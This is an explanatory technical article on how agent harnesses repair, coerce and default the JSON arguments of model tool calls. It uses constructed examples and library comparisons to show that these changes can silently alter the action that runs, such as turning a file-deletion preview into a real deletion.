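# When lenient parsing of model output silently changes what an agent does

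## How does text written by a model become an action?

In an AI agent, the model requests an action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, by writing text. Ordinary software then reads the text and carries out the request. Many systems parse the text leniently, meaning they accept input that breaks the expected format. When a request is malformed, incomplete or ambiguous, they fix it and carry on. The action that runs can then differ from the one the model wrote, and nobody sees an error.

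The word "agent" has had many meanings. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* puts more weight on autonomy, but it also describes agents as using tools to act on their environment.

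OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a tool as functionality that a developer tells the model it can use, such as looking up the weather or issuing a refund. The model can only write a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool needs. A program around the model, called the harness, parses the call, runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* presents this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model decides when and how to call them. The model receives the tool's description before the call and the result afterwards, but never the tool's code, so its only information about what the call did is what the harness sends back.

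### JSON, schemas and an example tool

Most tool calls carry their arguments in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for structured data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, allows strings, numbers, the booleans true and false, and null. It also allows arrays, which are ordered lists of values, and objects, which are unordered sets of name/value pairs. A value's type depends on its punctuation, so 30 is a number, while "30" in quotation marks is a string.

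A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts, usually in a language named JSON Schema. The following tool, delete_files, is a constructed example:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "description": "Deletes the files in a folder. If dry_run is true, only lists them.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "older_than_days": {"type": "integer", "default": 0},
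      "dry_run": {"type": "boolean", "default": false}
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

Only the path is required. The argument older_than_days limits the deletion to files above a certain age, and its default of 0 includes every file in the folder. If dry_run is true, the tool lists the files it would delete without deleting them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out log files more than a month old. A correct call would be:

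```json
{"name": "delete_files",
 "arguments": {"path": "/srv/app/logs", "older_than_days": 30}}
```

The call omits dry_run, so the default of false applies. The tool deletes every file in /srv/app/logs that is more than 30 days old.

### The path of a tool call

The harness first sends the conversation and the list of tools to the provider, the company or server that runs the model. The provider's software puts the tool definitions into the prompt, in a syntax used in the model's training. The model then generates tokens, or short pieces of text, one at a time. To call a tool, it generates a marker that opens the call, then the tool's name and arguments. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes this as "rather crude in-band signalling", because the request is in the same stream as the model's ordinary prose.

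Anthropic does not publish the exact format its Claude models use to write tool calls. Ronacher reconstructs it from leaked fragments as an XML-like markup, though he is not certain of the details. In his reconstruction, a simple string such as a file path appears as plain text, while a list of objects appears as JSON inside the markup. If he is right, a single call can mix two notations, each with its own rules.

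Nothing so far forces the text to be valid. Some providers offer constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks every token that would break a given format. Without it, the model follows a convention it learned in training and sometimes gets it wrong.

Next, the provider's parser has to find the call in the raw text and turn it into data. Commercial providers hide this stage, but vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a public parser for each of several model families. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the operator picks the parser to match the model family, since some families write calls as JSON, some as a Python list and some inside tags. The parser for Salesforce's xLAM models looks for several formats, including bare JSON arrays, code blocks and tagged passages. Strict mode, a setting that makes calls conform to their schemas, is optional when the model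 can choose whether to call a tool. *Tool Calling* warns that without it, arguments "may occasionally be malformed or violate the function's parameter schema". The harness receives the parser's interpretation of the model's text, so lenient parsing may already have happened by then.

Providers deliver the call's arguments in different forms. OpenAI sends them as a string of JSON text, which the harness must parse. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness reads the arguments from an object that the provider has already separated into names and values.

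A harness that does its own parsing has some latitude in how strict to be, and the two JSON standards differ on whether it should accept invalid text. Bray's requires a parser to accept every valid JSON text and permits it to accept invalid text as well. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript language, advises against accepting anything that does not conform. Both are meant to define the same grammar, so they agree on what valid JSON is. A parser that accepts text with a missing brace complies with the first standard but goes against the advice of the second.

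Once the call exists as data, software can validate it by checking it against the schema. For delete_files, the software checks that there is a path, that older_than_days (if present) is an integer, and that dry_run (if present) is a boolean. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires the servers that offer tools to validate all inputs. It also recommends that the harness pass errors, such as a date in the wrong format, to the model so that it can correct the call.

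Many harnesses also have an approval check, a program or person that decides whether the call may run. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the developer supplies a function that receives the tool's name and arguments while execution waits. The function can ask a user, and it can allow the call, deny it with a reason, or allow it with different arguments. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the software show the user the arguments before it contacts the tool's server. The server then validates the call itself, so a person may approve a call that the server has not yet checked.

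The executor finally carries out the call. For delete_files it could be a single function that asks the operating system to remove files. Tools that run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) have a longer last stretch. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, divide the path of a command into five "hops":

1. the tool writes out the arguments as text;
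2. a wrapper in the harness passes them to a shell;
3. the shell parses them;
4. the operating system's process interface hands them to a program;
5. the program parses them again.

Each hop can alter the command. In one of their examples, console.log("test") loses its quotation marks and arrives as console.log(test), which looks for a variable named test instead of printing the word "test".

The harness then returns the result to the model, which may write another call, and the cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

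### The intended action

To determine whether a call has changed along this path, Yang and colleagues compare it with the call as the model emitted it. The intended action is the one the emitted call denotes under the tool's description. If *a* is the intended action and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the action that the receiver at hop *i* reads, the call arrives as intended when *r<sub>i</sub>* = *a* at every hop. Otherwise, the first divergence is the smallest *i* for which *r<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *a*. The comparison is between actions, not strings. JSON objects are unordered, so a harness that moves older_than_days in front of path changes the text but not the action.

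This definition deliberately leaves out the user's goal. In a constructed example, the user wants to delete logs older than 30 days, but the model writes 3 instead of 30. The call denotes deleting everything older than three days. A harness that runs it has changed nothing, and the loss of nearly four weeks of logs is the model's error. A harness that silently replaced the 3 with 30 would help the user, but it would still run something other than the call. Yang and colleagues define it this way to separate generation errors from changes made between the model's output and the action. The distinction matters in practice because a better model might prevent generation errors but would not prevent those later changes.

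It also leaves out what the model "meant". Text that the model wrote before the call may hint at a different value, but the call is the request that the harness received, and only the call has a defined meaning under the tool's description.

A call that does not parse has no such meaning. Suppose, in another constructed case, that generation stops early and the arguments end like this:

```text
{"path": "/srv/app/logs", "older_than_days": 3
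```

A program can add the missing brace and obtain a valid call that deletes files older than three days. But the model might have been about to write 30 or 365, or to set dry_run to true. All of these calls begin with the same characters, so the text doesn't show which one the model would have written. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a command whose text is wrong for its shell is wrong as emitted, and its failure is a generation error. A repair layer, which is software that alters such text until it parses, replaces that failure with an action, and it can only guess which one. Some guesses are much safer than others. If the model wrote a complete set of arguments but put an extra comma before the closing brace, removing the comma leaves little doubt about which call it was writing.

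### Repair, coercion and default values

Repair is one of three ways lenient software changes a call, and it applies only to text that does not parse. Coercion applies to a call that parses but contains a value of the wrong type. For example, if the schema requires an integer for older_than_days and the model writes the string "30", coercion turns it into the number 30. Few people would object to that conversion, but a string such as "1 month" is harder to convert because the schema doesn't define how many days it stands for.

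Default values apply when an argument is missing. JSON Schema has a keyword for them, but JSON Schema's *Annotations* classes it as a description, so validation does not insert the value and the harness or the tool has to. The keyword typically signals that omitting an argument means the same as writing the default. On that reading, a call to delete_files without dry_run means a real deletion, and filling in the default, false, changes nothing.

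Problems arise when the software loses a value that the model did write. Ronacher examined the compressed code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and found that it silently drops arguments with names it does not expect. In another constructed example, a harness that handled delete_files the same way could receive a call with "dryRun": true, a misspelling of dry_run. It would discard the unknown name, supply false for the argument that now appeared to be missing, and delete files that the call was meant only to list.

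Each of these changes makes the action that runs differ from the call the model wrote, and a harness can make any of them with or without telling the agent. Yang and colleagues count a change as silent when the result returned to the agent contains neither an error flag nor a message about parsing or quoting. A change is still silent if the only warning is in a log file that the agent never reads.

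When a harness reports a problem with a call, the model can try again. In an example from Anthropic, a call to a weather tool lacks the required location. The harness returns an error that names the missing argument, and Claude retries two or three times if necessary before apologising to the user. If the harness filled in a location automatically instead, it would return an ordinary weather report, possibly for the wrong city.

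Some silent changes are deliberate. HexDocs' *User Input*, the guide to a third-party library for Claude Code, recommends changing a call's arguments at the approval check to limit what a command can reach. Claude then sees the result but is not told about the change, so it may continue working with a wrong assumption about what it has just done.

Developers make parsers lenient because models get details of the format wrong, and rejecting a call means the model has to generate another one even when the substance of the first was right. Ronacher inspected failed edits in which the old and new text were correct to the byte. Pi, the coding agent that received them, had rejected the calls because the model had added fields that were not in the schema.

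## What does a repair layer do to a malformed tool call?

Some of a repair layer's edits only remove characters that carry no information about the call, such as code fences. Others add text the model never wrote, such as the end of a file path.

Two open-source projects show which faults repair layers look for. json_repair is a Python library by Stefano Baccianella that fixes malformed JSON from language models and other sources. AtomCode, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has its own repair module in the package atomcode-core. Their lists largely overlap:

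- Code fences: the model puts three backticks before and after the JSON, as it would when showing code to a person.
- Trailing commas: a comma follows the last argument, which Python and JavaScript allow but JSON does not.
- Wrong or missing quotation marks: the model uses single marks, or leaves them off an argument's name.
- Unescaped characters: a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash in front of it, and a backslash in a Windows path needs a second backslash.
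- Missing commas or brackets.
- Truncation: the text stops before the call is complete.

Baccianella's documentation for json_repair describes the mistakes models make as "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content". That is true of some mistakes, but others leave too little information in the text to tell what the content was.

### A repair chain, step by step

AtomCode's repair function receives the name of the tool and the text of the arguments. In version 4.23.1 of atomcode-core, it tries four methods in order and stops at the first one that produces valid JSON:

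1. Direct parse. If the text is already valid, the function returns it unchanged.
2. Syntactic fixes. The function doubles invalid backslashes, strips code fences, replaces single quotation marks, inserts commas between fields, puts quotation marks around bare names, removes trailing commas and appends missing closing braces. Then it parses the text again.
3. Tool-specific extraction. For edit_file, a tool that replaces one passage of a file with another, a separate function ignores the rules of JSON and cuts the text at the names of the arguments.
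4. Key-value extraction. The function scans the text for anything that looks like a name, a colon and a value, and builds a new object from what it finds.

If all four fail, the function returns the original text, so that the harness can report the parse error to the model.

json_repair also starts with a direct parse, using Python's standard parser. Only if that fails does it run its own parser, which follows the grammar of JSON and applies simple rules where the text departs from it. A caller can skip the direct parse to save time, but the documentation for json_repair warns that valid JSON may then come out with a different structure or different values.

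If the model puts the log-deletion call from the previous section inside a code fence and adds a comma after the 30, the direct parse in AtomCode's chain fails at the first backtick. The syntactic fixes then remove the fence and the comma, and the remaining text parses as a request to delete log files more than 30 days old, which is the only reasonable reading of the original text.

The later steps are less reliable. In this constructed example, the model writes a duration where the schema requires a number of days:

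```text
{"path": "/srv/app/logs", "older_than_days": 2 weeks}
```

The direct parse fails at the word "weeks", and none of the syntactic fixes applies to it. The tool is not edit_file, so the function goes on to key-value extraction. It finds the path, then the name older_than_days, and reads digits until they stop. It skips "weeks" because no colon follows. The result is:

```json
{"path": "/srv/app/logs", "older_than_days": 2}
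```

The model specified two weeks, but the tool deletes everything more than two days old. Validation doesn't catch the error, because the schema requires an integer and 2 is an integer.

The extraction step for edit_file exists because models often put source code into its arguments without escaping the quotation marks. The next example, also constructed, changes one line of a Python file:

```text
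{"file_path": "config.py", "old_string": "name = "x"", "new_string": "name = "y""}
```

A person can see that the call replaces `x` with `y`. The code in atomcode-core takes everything between the names `old_string` and `new_string` as the old text and removes all the quotation marks at its end, including the one that belongs to the Python code. This leaves `name = "x`, with no closing mark. The function removes only the final mark from the new text, which correctly leaves `name = "y"`. If the tool then makes an exact replacement, the line in the file becomes `name = "y""`, which is not valid Python, even though the agent asked for a correct edit.

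### One plausible reading or several

An edit is safe when every plausible reading of the faulty text gives the same call. The table sorts the common edits by this criterion.

| Fault | Edit | Plausible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence around a complete object | Remove the fence | One |
| Comma before a closing brace | Remove the comma | One |
| No comma between two complete fields | Insert a comma | One |
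| Argument name without quotation marks | Add the marks | One |
| Unescaped quotation mark inside a string | Choose where the string ends | Several |
| Backslash that could be part of a path or of a special character | Double it or leave it | Several |
| Name and colon with no value | Insert null or an empty string, or drop the name | Several |
| Value cut off before its end | Close it where it stops | Several |

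jsonrepair-rs, a repair library written in Rust, has a rule for text with missing or unescaped quotation marks, such as `{"a":"b,c,"d":"e"}`. It ends the first string at the comma before the next quotation mark, so `a` has the value `b,c` and `d` has the value `e`. That is probably right, but the text could also be a single argument, `a`, whose value contains quotation marks that the model did not escape. If so, the repair has turned part of a value into a separate argument.

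Backslashes are ambiguous because JSON uses them for special characters. A backslash followed by n means a line break, but the same two characters can also occur in a Windows path. Suppose a model writes this path without doubling its backslashes (a constructed example):

```text
{"path": "C:\Users\new"}
```

The direct parse fails because JSON does not allow a backslash before a capital U. atomcode-core doubles that backslash but leaves the one before the n unchanged, so the path contains a line break after "Users". rsclaw, another open-source agent, doubles both and recovers the path. Its rule is based on the assumption that text which fails to parse is more likely to contain Windows paths than line breaks. If the text is instead a multi-line document with one bad backslash, rsclaw's rule turns each line break into a literal backslash and n, while atomcode-core's rule keeps the line breaks.

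AtomCode's developers later added a check for drive letters such as D:, to preserve the backslashes in Windows paths. The check ran before the direct parse, so it could also alter valid JSON. In code comments, they describe a call to write a Python script that mentioned a correctly escaped Windows path. The check doubled the backslash in every escaped line break, so the script was saved as a single line. Python could not run it, and the agent kept trying to fix the encoding. The developers have since narrowed the check. The comments show that a repair layer has corrupted files in real use, but not how often.

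Even an edit with only one plausible reading can go wrong if the code applies it in the wrong place. Version 4.23.1 of atomcode-core removes trailing commas by deleting every comma directly before a closing brace or bracket, including those inside strings. Consider a constructed call to a search tool:

```text
{"pattern": "^[0-9]{3,}$",}
```

The pattern is a regular expression, a compact notation for matching text, that matches lines of three or more digits. The comma after it makes the direct parse fail. The repair removes both that comma and the one inside the pattern, which becomes ^[0-9]{3}$ and matches only lines of exactly three digits. The agent would get a shorter list of results with no sign that anything was missing. A later version of the module ignores commas inside strings.

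### Truncated calls

Truncation happens when the model reaches its output length limit or the connection drops. A truncated call can be interpreted in more ways than calls with the other faults.

A strict parser detects every truncated set of arguments. A JSON object ends with the brace that closes its opening brace, so any truncation leaves the object unclosed and the text invalid. A repair layer that adds the missing brace removes the only evidence in the text that something was lost.

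The repair layer may also lack the information needed to detect truncation. When a response ends, AtomCode's main loop receives a flag that marks whether the output was cut short. The repair function in atomcode-core receives only the tool's name and the argument text, so it cannot distinguish a missing brace in a finished response from one caused by the output limit.

Suppose a model is writing the following constructed call, which lists old files in a cache folder without deleting them:

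```json
{"path": "/data/build/cache", "older_than_days": 30, "dry_run": true}
```

Generation stops in the middle of the path:

```text
{"path": "/data/build
```

AtomCode's syntactic fixes add the missing brace but not the missing quotation mark, so the brace becomes part of the open string and the text still does not parse. Key-value extraction then finds the name path and an opening quotation mark, and it reads to the end of the text. It returns:

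```json
{"path": "/data/build"}
```

The repaired call is valid JSON and fits the schema, and default values fill in the two missing arguments. The model was generating a call to list old files in one folder, but the tool deletes every file in the parent directory, whatever its age.

Paths are especially vulnerable because the beginning of a path is often a valid path too. A path cut off just before a slash always names a directory higher up. If it were cut off after "/data/build/ca" instead, it would probably not exist and the tool would return an error.

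LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a function for parsing incomplete JSON. The official reference, LangChain's *parse_partial_json*, describes its input as a string that "may be missing closing braces". In the source code, reproduced in Supermodel Tools' *parse_partial_json()*, the function closes any open string, then any open brackets. If the result still does not parse, it also deletes characters from the end, one at a time, until it does. The table shows what both programs do with the example call when it is cut off at four points.

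| The text ends with | Arguments from atomcode-core | Arguments from LangChain | What delete_files does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "/data/build | path is "/data/build" | Same | Deletes every file in /data/build |
| "older_than_days": 3 | older_than_days is 3; dry_run is missing | Same | Deletes files in the cache more than 3 days old |
| "dry_run": tru | dry_run is the string "tru" | dry_run is missing | With AtomCode's arguments, fails if something checks types; with LangChain's, deletes files more than 30 days old |
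| "dry_run": true | All three, as written | Same | Lists files more than 30 days old |

In the third row, the model must have been writing `true`, because no other JSON value begins with `tru`. LangChain's function discards the argument anyway, and the default value turns a listing into a deletion.

In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) tested truncation by cutting argument texts at ten points and giving each piece to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, LangChain's parser closed the object and returned a count of 1. Strict parsers in Python and Go rejected the same text, and an agent framework the paper does not name passed it on unparsed. The test did not measure how often calls break off inside a number. The paper describes how truncation could enable an attack if an approval check decides on an incomplete call, but the researchers did not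 build such an attack.

Parsing incomplete JSON lets an interface show a tool call while the model is still writing it, and later fragments correct any wrong guess. Problems start when the harness treats a provisional result as final. In *Streaming tool call executed with empty args {}*, LangChain user backer-and reported such a case in version 1.2.14 of the framework's core package. The provider sent the tool's name with an empty fragment of arguments, then sent the real arguments. LangChain parsed the empty fragment as an empty object and ran the tool immediately. The tool required a web address, so the call failed, and the agent often repeated it until it hit its step limit. If the tool had required no arguments, it would have run on its default values and returned a normal result. This is one user's report, though the user tested eight providers and saw the same fragments from most of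 them.

Small code changes can also alter what happens to the same truncated tool call. Until February 2025, LangChain's function dropped an entire argument if the text stopped right after a backslash inside its value. A patch to *core* by balvisio (2025) made it keep the part of the string that had arrived. If the argument is optional, the tool now gets a shortened value instead of the default.

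Repair layers differ on whether to run the tool when nothing else works. agent-harness-rs, a Rust library for running agents, first cuts the text back to the longest beginning that it can turn into an object. If that fails, it looks for individual names and values, and as a last resort it returns an empty object, with the comment "empty args beat a failed turn". AtomCode's developers, who describe an empty object as "no better than the original garbage" in a comment in atomcode-core, return the faulty text so that the parse error comes to light. Both approaches end in an error with delete_files because the path is required, but a tool whose arguments are all optional would accept the empty object as a complete call and run.

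AtomCode can sometimes recover missing arguments from the text of the model's reply. According to atomcode-core's *atomcode_core/turn/runner.rs*, some models write the same call twice, once through the provider's tool-call channel and once as tagged text in the ordinary reply. If the tool-call copy lacks an argument, the harness takes it from the text copy. This is more reliable than guessing, because the model did write the value. If the two copies disagree, the harness keeps the value from the tool-call channel, so a path cut off at "/data/build" would stay that way even if the text contained the full path.

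### Schema-guided repair

The methods described so far mostly work without the schema. A repair layer that has the schema can rule out some readings. If an argument accepts only `"read"` or `"delete"` and the text stops after `"rea`, only `"read"` fits.

json_repair has a schema mode, which its documentation still labels as beta. It fills in missing values, drops arguments that the schema forbids and converts some values to the expected type. The caller can also choose an option named salvage, which goes further. According to json_repair, salvage fills in a required argument only when it can infer "a safe value". Four sources count as safe:

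- the default value in the schema;
- a constant, if the schema allows only one value;
- the first value in an enum, which is a list of permitted values;
- an empty array or object, if the schema allows one.

The constant must be right for any valid call. The default value reflects a choice by the tool's developer, although developers normally provide one for optional arguments. The first value in a list has no such justification. Suppose a tool named clean_up has a required argument, mode, whose permitted values are listed as "delete" and then "archive". If a call breaks off before the mode, salvage fills in "delete". If the developer had listed the values alphabetically, it would have filled in "archive". JSON Schema attaches no meaning to the order of these values, so the developer would have had no reason to think about it.

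Salvage also converts an array into an object by matching its items, in order, to the properties in the schema when it classifies the match as unambiguous. For delete_files, an array containing a path, the number 30 and the value true would fit the three arguments well. For a tool that takes a source folder and a destination folder, both items would be strings, so checking their types would not show whether they had been swapped.

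If no repair satisfies the schema, json_repair raises an error. A caller can't combine schema mode with its strict option, which raises an error for duplicate names, missing colons and other structural faults instead of repairing them. json_repair's examples of these faults don't include truncation.

BAML, a programming language for software that calls models, uses the schema to guide its parser, a method its makers call schema-aligned parsing. BAML's documentation links the method to Postel's Law, an old principle of internet engineering that programs should send strictly correct data but accept imperfect data. Gupta's *Prompting vs JSON Mode vs Function Calling vs Constrained Generation vs SAP* describes the method as a search for the edit with the lowest penalty. If *t* is the model's text and *V* is the set of all outputs that fit the schema, the parser returns the *v* in *V* with the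 lowest penalty *c*(*t*, *v*).

The simplest cost that Gupta mentions is Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Under that measure, the cheapest way to complete a truncated call is the shortest. Take the truncated call from the previous section, which ended with "older_than_days": 3, and compare four possible completions:

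| Completion | Characters to insert |
|---|---|
| 3} | 1 |
| 30} | 2 |
| 365} | 3 |
| 30, "dry_run": true} | 19 |

The parser would choose 3, the most destructive of the four. BAML's own cost function takes the schema into account, so its result may differ. But all four completions fit the schema, so the schema provides no basis for choosing between them.

Beyond punctuation, Gupta's list of what schema-aligned parsing corrects also includes misspelled argument names, superfluous arguments, incomplete objects and replies that contain several candidate answers, from which the parser picks the best. Two of these corrections can conflict. In the earlier example with "dryRun": true, a parser that treats the name as misspelled would rename it and leave the files untouched, while one that treats it as superfluous would drop it.

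Gupta reports results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how accurately models write tool calls, with 1,000 cases per model. GPT-4o mini scored 92.4% with schema-aligned parsing and 19.8% with its provider's own tool calling. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores were 94.4% and 78.1%. The gains are large, but Gupta works for the company that makes BAML, and the models are now several generations old. BAML also describes the schema to the model in its own compact notation, so the comparison does not isolate the parser's effect. The benchmark counts correct calls, so it doesn't measure how many incorrect ones were plausible and would have run without an error.

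agent-harness-rs uses the schema more cautiously. After a set of schema-guided repairs, it validates the whole call again, and if any problem remains, it discards all of them and returns to the original arguments. According to the comments in agent-harness-rs, the aim is never to make a bad input "differently-bad". The rule prevents half-repaired calls, but it cannot catch a wrong value that fits the schema, such as a path that stops at "/data/build".

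### What repair layers report

Most of these tools give the program that calls them little information about what they changed. jsonrepair, a Rust library with a similar purpose to json_repair, can keep a log of its repairs but does not do so by default. The other tools vary:

| Tool | What the calling program receives after a repair |
|---|---|
| atomcode-core | The repaired text, with no sign that it changed |
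| LangChain's parse_partial_json | The parsed object, with no sign that the text changed |
| json_repair | The repaired JSON, plus a list of repairs if the program turns logging on |
| jsonrepair | The repaired JSON, plus a log if the program turns logging on |
| rsclaw | The arguments, with a label: preserved or repaired |
| agent-harness-rs | The repaired text, a flag that marks a change, and short notes on the method |

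A repair layer can record what it changed. json_repair's demonstration page, *JSON fixer and linter online*, shows the repair actions along with the repaired JSON. The notes in agent-harness-rs are also useful, since "truncation repaired" gives a developer much more information than a bare flag. But these records go to the harness, so the change is still silent unless the harness also reports it to the agent.

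Hosted products also repair calls. Gram, a service for connecting models to tools, automatically repairs malformed JSON and reshapes arguments to fit the schema. Speakeasy's *Tool call healing* says the model receives a helpful message when its arguments fail validation, but mentions no message for successful repairs. Gupta's article on BAML likewise lists the parser's corrections without describing any notice to the program or the model.

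AtomCode's main loop tells the user when it drops a tool call but not when it alters one. If a provider returns a corrupted tool name, the loop discards the call and shows an error. If the arguments arrive inside an unwanted extra object, the loop unwraps them without any message. It also fills gaps from the model's text without a message. atomcode-core then saves the altered calls in the conversation history, so the model's input on the next turn includes the new arguments as if the model had written them. If the user has enabled the harness's own log of the response, that log also contains the altered calls.

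## How do type conversion and default values change a tool call?

A call can be valid JSON, and so need no repair, but still not match what the tool expects. It may have a number in quotation marks, use an argument name the tool doesn't have, or leave out an argument the tool needs. Harnesses and tool servers usually pass such calls to a validation library, which checks data against a schema. Many of these libraries also convert values and fill in missing ones, because programmers use them for web forms too, where values tend to arrive as strings.

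### Pydantic's lax and strict modes

Pydantic is a Python validation library. Its *Conversion Table* lists the values that lax and strict modes accept for each expected type. Lax mode, the default, converts a value whenever there is a rule for it. Strict mode mostly accepts only values that already have the right type. If a field expects an integer and receives the string "123", lax mode returns the number 123 and strict mode raises an error.

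If the server behind delete_files, the hypothetical tool from the first section, uses lax mode, it accepts "30" for older_than_days because the string contains only digits, and 30.0 because it is a whole number. It rejects "1 month" and 30.5. These rules are cautious, since each accepted value has one obvious reading. But lax mode also converts booleans to integers, so "older_than_days": true becomes 1, and the tool deletes everything more than a day old.

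Converting numbers to times is riskier. Pydantic reads a plain number in a duration field as seconds. In a made-up variant of delete_files, a duration field named older_than replaces older_than_days. If the model writes 30, meaning days, the tool deletes every file more than 30 seconds old. In a date-and-time field, Pydantic reads a number as seconds or milliseconds since the start of 1970. If the model writes 20260105 for 5 January 2026, Pydantic converts it to a time on 23 August 1970, and a search for invoices since that date returns every invoice the company has.

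Strict mode rejects both numbers. It is a little looser with JSON than with Python data. JSON has no date type, so Pydantic still accepts dates written as strings.

Developers have a practical reason to prefer the lax approach. Docker's agent software originally parsed each tool's arguments once, strictly. When the arguments didn't match, the model would retry, "usually with the same mistake", according to trungutt (2026) in *feat(tools): generic input-shape repair for tool calls (validate-then-repair)*. This observation comes from one developer, who gives no count, but it explains why the project added a layer that adjusts the arguments after validation fails.

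### When "false" becomes true

Models sometimes write a boolean as a string. Pydantic converts "false", "no", "off" and a few other spellings to false, converts their opposites to true, and rejects any other string with an error. It would reject "tru", the string left by the truncated call in an earlier example.

Zod, a validation library for JavaScript and TypeScript, has a boolean coercion function that converts the string "false" to true. Zod's *Defining schemas* defines it as a call to JavaScript's built-in Boolean function, which returns true for any string that isn't empty. When a user reported this as a bug in *coerce.boolean incorrect*, the first reply called the behaviour normal, and another user disagreed. Zod's documentation now warns that the function "may not work how you expect". Zod also has a safer function, stringbool, which recognises a fixed list of words and rejects the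 rest.

The harm from this conversion depends on the argument. If "dry_run": "false" became true in a call to delete_files, the tool would list files instead of deleting them. If "overwrite": "false" became true in a call to a hypothetical copy_file tool, the tool would replace a file it should have kept.

Ajv, a JSON Schema validator for JavaScript, converts types only if the developer turns that option on. According to Ajv's *Type coercion rules*, the only strings it converts to booleans are "true" and "false", but it converts null to 0 where the schema requires a number, false where it requires a boolean, and an empty string where it requires a string. A model might well write null for older_than_days to mean that there is no age limit or that it doesn't know the limit. Ajv turns this into 0, which includes every file. If the model also writes null for dry_run, Ajv turns that into false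 and the tool deletes the files.

The table compares the results. The Zod column assumes that the developer chose the coercing version of each type, where one exists.

| Value in the call | Expected type | Pydantic, lax | Pydantic, strict | Ajv with coercion | Zod with coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | Number | 30 | Error | 30 | 30 |
| "false" | Boolean | false | Error | false | true |
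| "yes" | Boolean | true | Error | Error | true |
| true | Number | 1 | Error | 1 | 1 |
| null | Number | Error | Error | 0 | 0 |
| "a.log" | List of strings | Error | Error | ["a.log"], if the list option is on | Error |

### Single values and JSON inside strings

In the last row of the table, the model makes the common mistake of writing one value where the schema requires a list. With its list option on, Ajv wraps the value in a list, which is almost certainly right for "a.log". With the same option, Ajv also unwraps a one-item list where the schema requires a single value.

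Wrapping a string in a list works less well when the string stands for several values. In a constructed example, the model writes "a.log, b.log" where the tool expects a list of files. Wrapping produces a list with one item, which the tool treats as a single filename. If the tool reports that no such file exists, the agent can recover. But if the list names files to exclude from a deletion, the tool deletes both.

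Models also write a list or an object as JSON text inside a string, such as "[\"a.log\", \"b.log\"]". A harness can decode the string a second time and obtain the two names. But in some calls the string is what the tool needs, as in this constructed request to write a settings file:

```json
{"path": "settings.json",
 "content": "{\"account\": 9007199254740993}"}
```

A file-writing tool should save its content argument character for character, even when the text looks like JSON. If the harness decodes every string that looks like JSON, it will turn the content into an object, and the tool will either fail or convert the object back into text, possibly with changes. The harness can avoid this by checking the schema, which requires a string for content. Checking the schema isn't enough when a tool takes a string and then decodes it itself. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed 106 public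 tool servers and found 24 tools that do this. All 24 mention it in their descriptions, but none marks it in its schema.

### Large integers

Many programs cannot exactly store the account number in that example, 9007199254740993. JSON sets no limit on the length of a number, but JavaScript and some other software store JSON numbers as doubles, a 64-bit format with 53 binary digits of precision. Doubles can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>53</sup> (9007199254740992), but only even numbers just above that. The account number is 2<sup>53</sup> + 1, halfway between two doubles, and the standard rounding rule picks the lower one. The program stores 9007199254740992 and reports no error.

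An error of one part in nine quadrillion is irrelevant in a measurement, but it changes which account an account number identifies. In a constructed example, a model calls a payment tool with "to_account": 9007199254740993, and the tool pays the owner of account 9007199254740992 if that account exists. A type check does not catch the change because the value is still an integer. Some kinds of account number include check digits that would expose it, but a plain database identifier does not.

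Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a deployed software stack that reads integers above 2<sup>53</sup> as floating-point numbers and loses their last digits. They have not named it while its developers deal with their report. A validator can catch the problem if it checks the range. Zod has an integer type that accepts only numbers small enough to be exact, so it would reject the payment call, where the rounded number is still too large. Zod's ordinary number type accepts any finite number, so it would accept the call.

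Developers usually declare identifiers as strings to prevent rounding. This also preserves leading zeros, which Pydantic drops when it converts "00482" to an integer. But if any component along the path converts the string to a number, the identifier can still be rounded.

### How a preview becomes a deletion

In the coercion examples, the software at least used the value the model wrote. It can also discard the value, and the first section gave a short example with a misspelled dry_run. Here is the full call (constructed), from an agent that wants to see which log files a deletion would remove:

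```json
{"name": "delete_files",
 "arguments": {"path": "/srv/app/logs",
               "older_than_days": 30,
               "dryRun": true}}
```

The server describes the arguments to Pydantic like this:

```python
class DeleteFiles(BaseModel):
    path: str
    older_than_days: int = 0
    dry_run: bool = False
```

The call then passes through five steps:

1. The JSON parser reads three names and three values. The text is valid.
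2. The harness validates the call against the schema. The path is present and the age is an integer. The schema doesn't mention dryRun, but JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields unless the schema sets a keyword named additionalProperties to false. The call passes.
3. Pydantic builds the arguments for the tool. Its setting for extra fields defaults to 'ignore' in Pydantic, so it drops dryRun.
4. The call now has no value for dry_run, so Pydantic uses the default, False.
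5. The tool deletes every log file more than 30 days old.

No step produces an error, so whether the agent notices the mistake depends on the tool's output. "Deleted 214 files" would reveal it, though too late to prevent the deletion. A bare list of file names would look exactly like the preview the agent asked for.

Hardly anyone who saw "dryRun": true would conclude that the caller wanted the files deleted. One could still blame the model, because the tool's description gives dryRun no meaning, so on a strict reading of the definition by Yang and colleagues, the call denoted a deletion with a meaningless extra field. But the software also discarded a clear sign of trouble, a field name it didn't recognise.

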